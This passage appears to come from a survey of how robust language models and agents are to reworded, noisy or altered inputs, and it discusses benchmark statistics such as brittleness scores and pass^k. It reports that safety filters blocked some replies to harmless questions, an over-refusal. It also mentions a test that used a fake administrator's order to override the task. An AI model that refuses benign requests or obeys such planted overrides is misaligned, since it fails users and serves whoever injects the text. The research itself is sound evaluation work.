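Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that text from a language model may be easier for other models to process, which would hide some sensitivity to human rewording. By contrast, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the scores of nearly all models on nearly all tasks, while changes to sentence structure had mixed effects and sometimes helped. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

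Worked examples in the prompt don't reliably fix sensitivity to rewording and typos either. Habba and colleagues found that such examples consistently narrowed the spread of scores. In Brittlebench, however, adding them increased the harm from quotation marks to Qwen3 8B from 16.5 to 27.3 points, and the harm from typos to Qwen3 32B from 7.5 to 18.3 points.

Some of the largest drops came from the two tests with free-form replies. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5 points. On HumanEval, word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, for example by writing "number" as "numbe r", so the programs could not run. The HumanEval result is weaker evidence of brittleness than the size of the drops suggests, because splitting a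 name in a program may change the task, and the check on meaning covered only the multiple-choice tests.

### How often an edit changes the ranking

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A buyer who chose the top model on a clean test might therefore have chosen a different one if the questions had contained typos.

The 63% figure counts any change of order, however slight. Rank correlation shows how large the changes were. Its formula for six models is

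ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (6 × 35),

where d is the number of places each model moves. If two neighbours swap places, each moves by one, Σd² is 2, and ρ is 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average ρ of 0.91, little more than one such swap per benchmark. Quotation marks and new lines reshuffled the models much more, with averages of 0.67 and 0.63.

Some swaps are unsurprising because the models had similar scores on clean prompts. The two 70B Llama models were less than two points apart, and each Qwen3 model was about three points from the next. Sclar and colleagues provide stronger evidence that edits can reverse a real difference. When they compared Llama 2 13B with the 70B version, changing the layout reversed a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, the leads before and after the change were both statistically significant.

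### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers might help it work out what a damaged question means. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5, using questions with typos, deleted words and extra spaces. Reasoning raised accuracy on clean questions from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced the average drop in accuracy on damaged ones from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points. This reduction of about 15% is statistically significant but small.

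One possible reason is that the edits also damage the reasoning. GPT-5 rated Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100, and the ratings were about two points lower on damaged questions. Reasoning with higher ratings more often led to the right answer. But GPT-5 saw the damaged question and the correct answer when rating the reasoning, so its ratings are not an independent measure of how well Claude reasoned.

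### Dividing the variance between questions and wordings

A model that answers half its questions correctly may fail on the same questions under every wording, or on different ones when the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues distinguish these cases with a brittleness score, the share of the variance in correctness that comes from changes in wording rather than from the difficulty of the questions.

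To calculate it, record each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings for which the model answers question i correctly, and let P be the average of pᵢ over all questions. The variance of the answers to question i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero if the model is always right or always wrong on that question, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model is right half the time. The variance due to wording is the average over questions:

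V(wording) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = P − average of pᵢ².

The variance due to the questions is the variance of the pᵢ themselves:

V(question) = average of pᵢ² − P².

Adding the two cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves P − P², or P(1 − P), which is the variance of all the answers taken together. The brittleness score is therefore

V(wording) / (P(1 − P)).

Suppose two models each answer three questions, with each question worded four ways. Model A gets 4, 2 and 0 wordings right on the three questions, and model B gets 4, 4 and 3.

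| | Model A (4, 2, 0) | Model B (4, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 92% |
| Questions right in every wording | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance due to wording | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Variance due to the questions | 0.167 | 0.014 |
| Total variance | 0.250 | 0.076 |
| Brittleness score | 33% | 82% |

For model A, only the second question contributes to the variance due to wording. Its pᵢ is 0.5, so the contribution is 0.25, and the average over three questions is 0.083. For model B, only the third question contributes. Its contribution is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the average is 0.063. Model B is better in practice, because it makes only one error in twelve answers and fewer of its answers change with the wording. But its brittleness score is much higher because it has almost no consistently hard questions, so its one error makes up most of a very small total.

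The score can therefore rise as a model improves. A model that failed on each question in one wording out of a hundred would have 99% accuracy and a brittleness score of 100%, while one that always failed on the same half of the questions would have 50% accuracy and a brittleness score of 0%. A high score for a strong model may mean only that its few errors are scattered, so testers should report the variance due to wording as well as its share of the total variance.

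In Brittlebench, wording accounts for roughly half the variance for most open-weight models and just over a quarter for the commercial ones. The commercial models also have less total variance, so they are less affected by wording on this measure. If a future model has a higher share than Claude Opus 4.5, comparing the two could be misleading without their total variances. A harsher set of edits would raise every model's share.

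The same calculation can show which benchmarks are most affected by wording. On MMLU and GPQA, the edits account for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models know most of the material, so small errors caused by the wording make up more of the remaining variance. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is a hard test, so guessing seems a better explanation there. A model that guesses among four options has a pᵢ near 0.25 on every question, which also produces a high brittleness score.

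### Random variation counted as an effect of wording

Some answers would have changed even if the prompt had not been edited, and the brittleness score counts these changes as effects of wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time under every wording. The wording then has no effect, but the variance across single answers is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the calculation above attributes all of it to wording.

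Romanou and colleagues give a fuller version of the formula, with a third term for the variance between runs of the same prompt. They ran each prompt only once, so they could not estimate this term. They assume it is close to zero because they used nearly deterministic settings, such as temperature zero for Claude, which makes the model choose its most likely next word. They acknowledge that some variation may remain, particularly in models accessed through a company's servers.

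Random variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question can be substantial at ordinary settings. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half as large as the noise from repeated answers.

### The effect of reporting the largest drop

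The accuracy table above shows the most harmful edit in each family, which is a stricter measure than the average. For Claude Opus 4.5, the word-level drop of 6.5 points comes from runs of extra spaces, and the average drop over all six word-level edits is 3.2 points. GPT-5's word-level drop is 9.3 points in the table and 5.5 on average. Claude's padding figure is even less typical, because quotation marks lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points while spaces and new lines raised it. On average, padding raised Claude's accuracy by 0.2 points.

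Selecting the largest of several drops also exaggerates the effect when the measurements are noisy. Suppose six edits have no effect, and each measured drop has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The largest measured drop will then average about 1.3 points. With three edits, it will average about 0.8. The word-level family has six edits and the others have three, so it would look slightly more harmful even if every edit were harmless.

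The published figures also leave out improvements. All three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, but its entry in the table is 0.0. To estimate how the model will do with a user who phrases things differently, a reader needs the average effect, including the gains. The largest drop is more useful to a company planning for the worst phrasing its customers are likely to use.

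### Right answers that the scoring missed

Part of the apparent sensitivity may come from how testers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt templates with different instructions and answer formats. They scored most answers in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, or used fixed rules to find the answer in its reply. The flexible method had another language model judge whether the reply was right, given the question and the correct answer.

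With rigid scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on the science test but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

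The cause seems to be the quality of the rules rather than the use of rules. For a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

A serious objection to the early studies is that their scoring methods could count a change in how a model phrases its answer as an error, even when the change would not mislead a user. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the options, and Mizrahi and colleagues counted answers on two of their three benchmarks as correct only if they matched the official text exactly.

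Brittlebench probably has some of the same problem. Its prompts require models to put the letter of their answer inside a tag, and a program reads only what the tag contains. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and quotation marks. Most questions have four or five options, so guessing would give roughly 20 to 25%. The much lower score suggests that many replies contained no answer the program could read.

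Claude's results support the same conclusion. Its clean accuracy is 78.6% in the main results but 92.0% in the analysis of step-by-step reasoning, which excluded replies with no readable answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces together lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results and 2.8 in the reasoning analysis. The reasoning analysis also pools all the questions, so larger benchmarks count for more, which may explain some of the difference. Typos lowered Claude's accuracy by only about two points on MMLU, the best known of the six tests.

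Better scoring does not remove the sensitivity, however. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% on GPQA. On the remaining 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. Hua and colleagues call this variation minimal, but it could matter to a user who gets a wrong answer because of the phrasing. Average accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as with the clinic messages in the first section.

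### Robustness as a result of competence

A different objection is that models are brittle mainly on tasks they haven't mastered. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from film-review sentiment classification to GPQA. They ran each question under 24 conditions, combining two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of added noise and two temperatures. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

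Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, every model was 95 to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in all 24 versions for between 81% and 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model becomes robust once it masters a task, so researchers may be able to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

Accuracy and consistency are partly linked by arithmetic, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. To allow for that, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent a model would be if its errors were spread at random. A model with 97% accuracy would answer all 24 versions correctly for about 48% of the questions (0.97²⁴). The real models did much better, but this baseline treats every question as equally hard. A model that always fails on the same three of 100 questions and never on the others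 has 97% accuracy and can be perfectly consistent. Beating the baseline therefore shows mainly that some questions are harder than others.

Like the correlation across tasks in TableShift, the 92.4% figure also pools easy and hard datasets. It shows that models are more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science, but not that the more accurate of two models is more consistent on the same task. OpenAI's two open-weight models are a clear exception to the link between accuracy and consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in accuracy by only about one point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

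A weak model can also be consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite results from a benchmark of questions about tables, which measures how much a model's score on each question varies. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, because it failed almost every time. Habba and colleagues likewise found that a model answered some questions correctly in every version and always got others wrong. Models are most sensitive to wording on questions between these extremes, which they can answer but not reliably.

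### Evidence that separates the explanations

Different tests can separate these explanations. If rigid scoring causes a drop, the drop should disappear when a careful judge re-marks the same replies, as most of the changes in average accuracy between templates did. If random variation is the cause, answers should change just as often when the prompt stays the same. If robustness depended only on competence, two models with the same accuracy on a task should be equally consistent.

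The human marking by Hua and colleagues is the best evidence that some sensitivity to prompts is real. People judged the replies, so rigid scoring can't explain the sensitivity, and the models always output their most likely next word, which leaves little room for random variation. However, the results cover only template changes and two models, Gemma 2 and GPT-4.1-mini.

The best estimate of the effect of typos and spacing is the 2.8-point drop for Claude Opus 4.5 with unreadable answers excluded. This loss is real but much smaller than the largest figures for prompt sensitivity. The competence explanation fits the differences between tasks fairly well, but it can't by itself account for the gap between the two OpenAI models. Small differences in how those models wrote their answers might contribute, since Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ignored only differences in capitals and spacing when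 they compared the text of the replies.

The explanations have different practical consequences. A developer can fix poor scoring without changing the model, and can reduce random variation by averaging several answers. If competence is the main factor, robustness on today's hard tasks should improve as models become more capable. If the weakness is specific to one model, the developer would have to change that model or switch to another.

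### Results on newer models

The developers of all eight models in Brittlebench have since released newer ones, so its figures are not a reliable guide to the models people use now. Robustness studies often lag behind new releases. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, put typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question, a useful range for finding where performance starts to fall. But they tested only open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, including Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

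*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested somewhat stronger models, though not the latest: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. The study expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests of increasing severity. It defined a model's "collapse" as the first level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The stronger models handled rewording, typos and changes of format well, as the competence explanation would predict for easy problems.

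The performance of all four models collapsed when the prompt also contained conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's order to override the task. These results are harder to interpret than those for typos, because a typo leaves the user's request unchanged, while someone who adds an instruction to disregard the problem may mean it. A model that obeys such an instruction has failed only if it should have recognised that the instruction was not genuine.

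## Repeated easy questions and altered agent tasks

Because a language model's answer to the same prompt can vary, some testers repeat each question and use two scores. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work such as programming, where a user can run several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a booking system. An airline can't choose the best of several attempts at a refund, so it needs the agent to be right every time.

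### What one try per question hides

Suppose two models each average 90% accuracy on a single try at 100 questions. Model A always gets the same 90 right and the other ten wrong. Model B has a 90% chance of getting each question right on every try.

| | One try | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

Asking each question once can't distinguish these models. But a user could learn not to give model A the ten hard questions, whereas model B's errors can occur on any question. In four tries at each question, model B will make at least one mistake on about a third of the questions.

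To estimate the two scores, a tester runs a question n times and counts the c correct answers. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The formulas go through every possible group of k attempts and give the share with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. With five correct answers in six attempts, there are 15 groups of four, and five of them avoid the error. Pass^4 is therefore 33%, while pass@4 is 100%. Simply raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and that shortcut makes models look more reliable than they are on average.

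### Families of four easy questions

Google DeepMind published a test of this kind in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers started from popular social-media posts about absurd mistakes by leading models and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

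The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants, which rename things, reorder clauses or change how a picture looks. The variants require the same skill as the seed but may have a different correct answer, so not all of them are strictly perturbations. Of the prompts, 316 include a picture and 228 are text only.

The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no access to search or other tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers against a key. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged only 3% of them possibly correct or defensible. Poor scoring, a serious problem in some studies of rewording and typos, therefore seems to have had little effect here.

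The main score is family pass^4. For each family f, it multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four prompts:

family pass^4(f) = pass^4(f, 1) × pass^4(f, 2) × pass^4(f, 3) × pass^4(f, 4).

The published figure is the average over the 136 families. It estimates the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 tries, four at each prompt. If a model answers three of a family's prompts correctly all six times and the fourth five times out of six, it scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%, for that family. If it answers the fourth correctly only three times, it scores zero.

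### Scores of the top five models

| Model | One try (pass@1) | Four tries at one prompt (pass^4) | Four tries at all four prompts (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

Family pass^4 spreads the models out much more than single tries do. Claude Opus 5.5, in twelfth place, is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Rare events also affect family pass^4 more. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's replies to these harmless questions, which alone lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The order of neighbouring models is less certain because the margins of error on the top five family scores range from ±4 to ±6.4 points.

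Kelly and colleagues define the reliability gap as family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 tries succeeds, minus family pass^4. The gap ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which got 68.7% of single tries right.

They interpret the gap as how often a model that can solve a family fails to solve it reliably. This overstates the models' abilities. Family pass@4 reaches 100% once a model gets one of the four prompts right on three of its six tries. A model that always fails the other three prompts would have a gap of 100 points, though it may be unable to answer them. In practice, the gap is close to 100% minus family pass^4. Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 on the same prompt measures erratic behaviour better. That difference is only 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, but 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

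### Errors tied to particular prompts

The top five models get about 97% of single tries right. If each try had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get four in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The five models actually average 95.5% on four tries and 85.8% on sixteen, so their errors must recur on certain prompts.

If the four prompts in a family failed independently, the family score would be about 0.955⁴, or 83%, only slightly below the actual 85.8%. Across the 12 best models, the actual score exceeds this kind of estimate by 1.9 to 7.8 points. The difference would be much larger if the errors came from lacking the skill that a family tests, because a model that couldn't count overlapping objects, for instance, would tend to fail all four prompts about them. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models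 made any error, it made errors on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time.

Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on one variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three prompts together produced only 11 wrong answers. The variant may contain a detail that misleads most models, such as an awkward arrangement of objects, or it may have a flaw that the checkers missed. Kelly and colleagues checked this family by hand and found no ambiguity, but they had people solve only the seed questions, so nobody measured how hard the variants are for people.

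Repeating a question is a poor way to fix errors of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on 97.8% of single tries, and its chance of at least one success in four tries is 97.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite makes more random errors, so four tries raise its chance of at least one success from 68.7% to 83.6%, but a user would still need to recognise which answer is right. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

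The score of 85.8% also applies only when the same few prompts are repeated. If a user gives one of these models sixteen different prompts, drawn at random from the exam, the chance of sixteen correct answers is again about 61%, because each new prompt has a 3% chance of being one the model fails.

Family pass^4 combines consistency of answer quality across repeated tries with robustness to a changed question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports separate results for consistency, robustness and predictability.

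### Predicting what a program will do

An all-or-nothing score adds much more for some models than for others. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict the output of 684 short programs. Each program came with its input from a public benchmark and ten altered inputs, which usually change the correct output.

| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Programs with all ten altered inputs right |
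|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are indistinguishable on the original inputs, but GPT-5.2 correctly predicts all ten altered cases for only slightly more than half of the programs. Its errors are again concentrated in certain programs. If the errors were independent, 79.6% accuracy per input would leave only 10% of the programs free of mistakes, so GPT-5.2 seems to follow many programs fully and others badly.

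GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to about 76% when Spiess and colleagues kept the original inputs and changed only the names of the variables. The benchmark is public, so GPT-5.2 may have learned some of the answers in training, but the other two models could have learned them too, and they lost almost no accuracy on the altered inputs. The researchers used each company's default settings, so differences in how much the models reasoned before answering could also explain part of the gap. All three models date from 2025.

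### Errors in reading pictures

About 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam are errors of visual perception. The most common involve the position or direction of something in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and the number of objects (23%). A language model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned these causes. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, then chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of visual errors at 72%.

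Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, which explains some of this concentration. But a prompt with a picture still produced at least roughly twice as many wrong answers as one without. Among the nine best models, family pass^4 ranges from 83% to 97% on text-only families and from 64% to 89% on families with pictures. The difference ranges from 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

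Many of the errors are small. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 16%, the model had trouble with something partly hidden, such as one key in a bunch. Small errors still count as wrong, and they would matter to someone who relies on a model to count stock from a photograph.

More reasoning doesn't help much on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. This suggests that the mistake usually happens when the model processes the image. Further reasoning about a wrong count can't correct it unless the model processes the image again.

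Some errors on text are more like the robustness failures that rewording causes. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and so missed a detail changed in the question. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition is different.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

These scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models made an error on it in four tries. The five models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Variants had to pass a similar filter with seven models.

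A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 easy questions, and models fail 0.1% of the time on 990 of them and 50% of the time on the other ten, so the overall failure rate is 0.6%. Five models each try every question four times, and the tester keeps the questions with at least one error in those 20 tries. All ten harder questions will almost certainly stay, along with about 20 of the others. A new model with the same abilities as the first five then fails 17% of the time on the questions that remain.

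The last step in building the exam lowered scores further. The researchers had written four variants per family and wanted three, so they dropped a flawed one or, if none had a flaw, the one that models passed most often.

ImageNet-A also kept only examples that its reference network got wrong, so that network scored near zero. That can't happen so directly here because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions. But newer models may share weaknesses with older ones from the same company. Of the seven models used to filter the variants, three were Google's, three were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. A prompt that only Claude models fail therefore had more chances to enter the exam than one that only OpenAI's models fail. OpenAI has four of the top six places, and the choice of filtering models may have contributed to that.

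The filter on human performance had the opposite effect. Four people tried each of 315 candidate seed questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and averaged 80.3% correct. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, which helped raise the human average to 90.8% on the 136 seeds in the final exam.

The top five models all score above 95% on a single try, which makes them more accurate than one careful person, even though the selection favoured people over models. The models' scores include the variants, but the best models found seeds and variants about equally hard. Most human errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. The exam therefore shows that leading models still fail on some questions that people find easy, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable.

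People and models make errors on different types of question. On the candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and most accurate on pictures (84%). On the final seeds, the models showed the reverse pattern, averaging 98% on mathematical tasks and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. A manager who assumes that the tasks employees find easy are safe to automate could therefore choose badly.

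### Agents with missing, irrelevant or false information

An agent has more ways to fail than a model that answers a single question, because it also relies on instructions, records and tools, and an early mistake can affect every later step. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, altered four kinds of information that an agent receives:

- the user's request
- the procedures or policies it has to follow
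- context from earlier work, such as summaries and past messages
- the descriptions of its tools

The researchers altered each of four sources of information in three ways, by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or replacing something true with something false. This gives 12 kinds of alteration, each affecting only one source.

The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers long tasks in ordinary software applications. The researchers took 25 tasks from each and made 12 altered versions of every task, so each model attempted 300 altered tasks per benchmark. Language models chose and wrote the alterations, and a separate model checked that each altered task kept its original goal and could still be solved. One of the ten tested models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, helped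 choose the alterations, which might have given it a slight advantage.

All ten models ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a scaffold (the program that passes a model its instructions and carries out its actions). Using the same scaffold for every model removes a major source of differences between agents, but this one may suit OpenAI's own model best.

The researchers report relative degradation,

100 × (C − P) / C,

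where C is the score on the clean tasks and P the score on the altered ones. A fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 20% to 15% both count as a 25% loss.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, altered | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
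| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
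| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model lost performance on both benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and by only 6.6 on Toolathlon, but the average relative loss was larger on Toolathlon, where the models started with lower accuracy.

A small relative loss doesn't make a model the best choice. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 has the smallest loss and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the largest, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scores higher on the altered tasks, 47.0 to 39.0.

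### Capability, rankings and 25 tasks

More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak. Xu and colleagues measured general capability with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The three models with the highest index scores, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost on average less than half as much as the others. With only ten models, the overall relation was not statistically significant on either benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, but they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on APEX-Agents.

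The models' rankings by loss were also almost unrelated across the two environments, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents but came sixth on Toolathlon, while GLM-5.1 moved from eighth to third.

This could mean that robustness is a property of the model and task together, as Xu and colleagues argue. But noisy measurements would also change the order, and 25 tasks per benchmark is a small sample. A clean score of 64% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The 300 altered tasks don't fix this because they are versions of the same 25.

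Relative losses are especially sensitive to small changes in the clean score when that score is low. GLM-5.2's 16% on Toolathlon corresponds to four solved tasks. With the same score on the altered versions, its relative loss would be 41% instead of 55.6% if it had solved three tasks, and about 65% if it had solved five. That range covers most of the gap between the middle and the bottom of the ranking.

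Some of the findings, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point drop on APEX-Agents, are too large to be luck. The detailed rankings are much less reliable. A company that wants to use one of these agents would do better to test it on many more than 25 of its own tasks.

### Which alterations did the most harm

For the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, the most harmful alterations differed between the two. On APEX-Agents, changes to procedures did the most damage, and irrelevant additions hurt more than missing or false information. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other combination of alteration type and target.

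Unlike the other altered tasks, those with necessary information missing require the agent to ask for it, and a simulated user then supplies the answer. In one task about a company takeover, the agent had to request a missing valuation figure before it could calculate the result. An agent that never asks will fail such tasks even if it copes well with irrelevant or false information. A developer might be able to fix that with a clearer instruction about when to ask.

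Subtle changes to tools harmed agents' performance more than obvious ones. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Xu and colleagues point out that a tool with a false description produces no error message when it runs, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong.

Success rates also don't measure how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an agent uses. Hunyuan-3-High's successful attempts used 73% more tokens on average on altered tasks than on clean ones. The median hardly changed, so a small number of very long attempts caused the increase. Someone who pays by the token would therefore pay more on average for altered tasks, even when the agent succeeds.

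To see how failures develop, Xu and colleagues read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the clean task and failed the altered one. The agent seldom questioned the altered information and often passed it on without checking. Agents vary from run to run, so a few of these failures might have happened without any alteration. The researchers describe the 30 as all such cases, with ten from APEX-Agents, but this seems inconsistent with the scores. If each score is the share of tasks solved, a fall from 88% to 47% over 300 altered tasks implies at least 120 such cases on APEX-Agents alone. The 30 are therefore probably a small part of the failures.

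## Comparing failure rates between kinds of system

The ten agents that Xu and colleagues tested lost about 22% of their average score on altered professional tasks, and the typical cardiovascular risk model lost 49% of its ability to discriminate between new patients. These figures don't show which kind of system is more robust, because the tasks, changes and scores all differ, and nobody knows whether an altered tool description is a harder test than a new group of patients.

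*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing measured rates meaningfully. The underlying quantities must be comparable, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. For example, it would not make sense to compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part.

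### Five requirements

For robustness tests, these conditions lead to five practical requirements:

- The systems do the same task on the same inputs.
- The changes to the inputs are equally difficult for all of them.
- If the tester searches for failures, the search is equally thorough for each system.
- The tester has the same access to each system, since someone who can see a model's internals can find failures that an outsider would miss.
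- The tester scores all the answers in the same way, including the number of attempts allowed.

The table applies these requirements to the main comparisons described so far and to *FLUKE* (2025) by Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, which compares small and large language models. A dash means the requirement did not apply.

| Study | Systems compared | Same task and inputs | Equal changes | Equal search | Equal access | Same scoring |
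|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | image classifiers | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Miller, Taori and colleagues | networks and classical models, on images | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Papernot and colleagues | networks and classical models, on digits | yes | no | no | partly | yes |
| RobustBench | image networks | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Simonetto and colleagues | networks for tables | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
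| Gardner and colleagues | boosted trees and networks, on tables | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Gulati and colleagues | clinical risk models | no | no | – | yes | yes |
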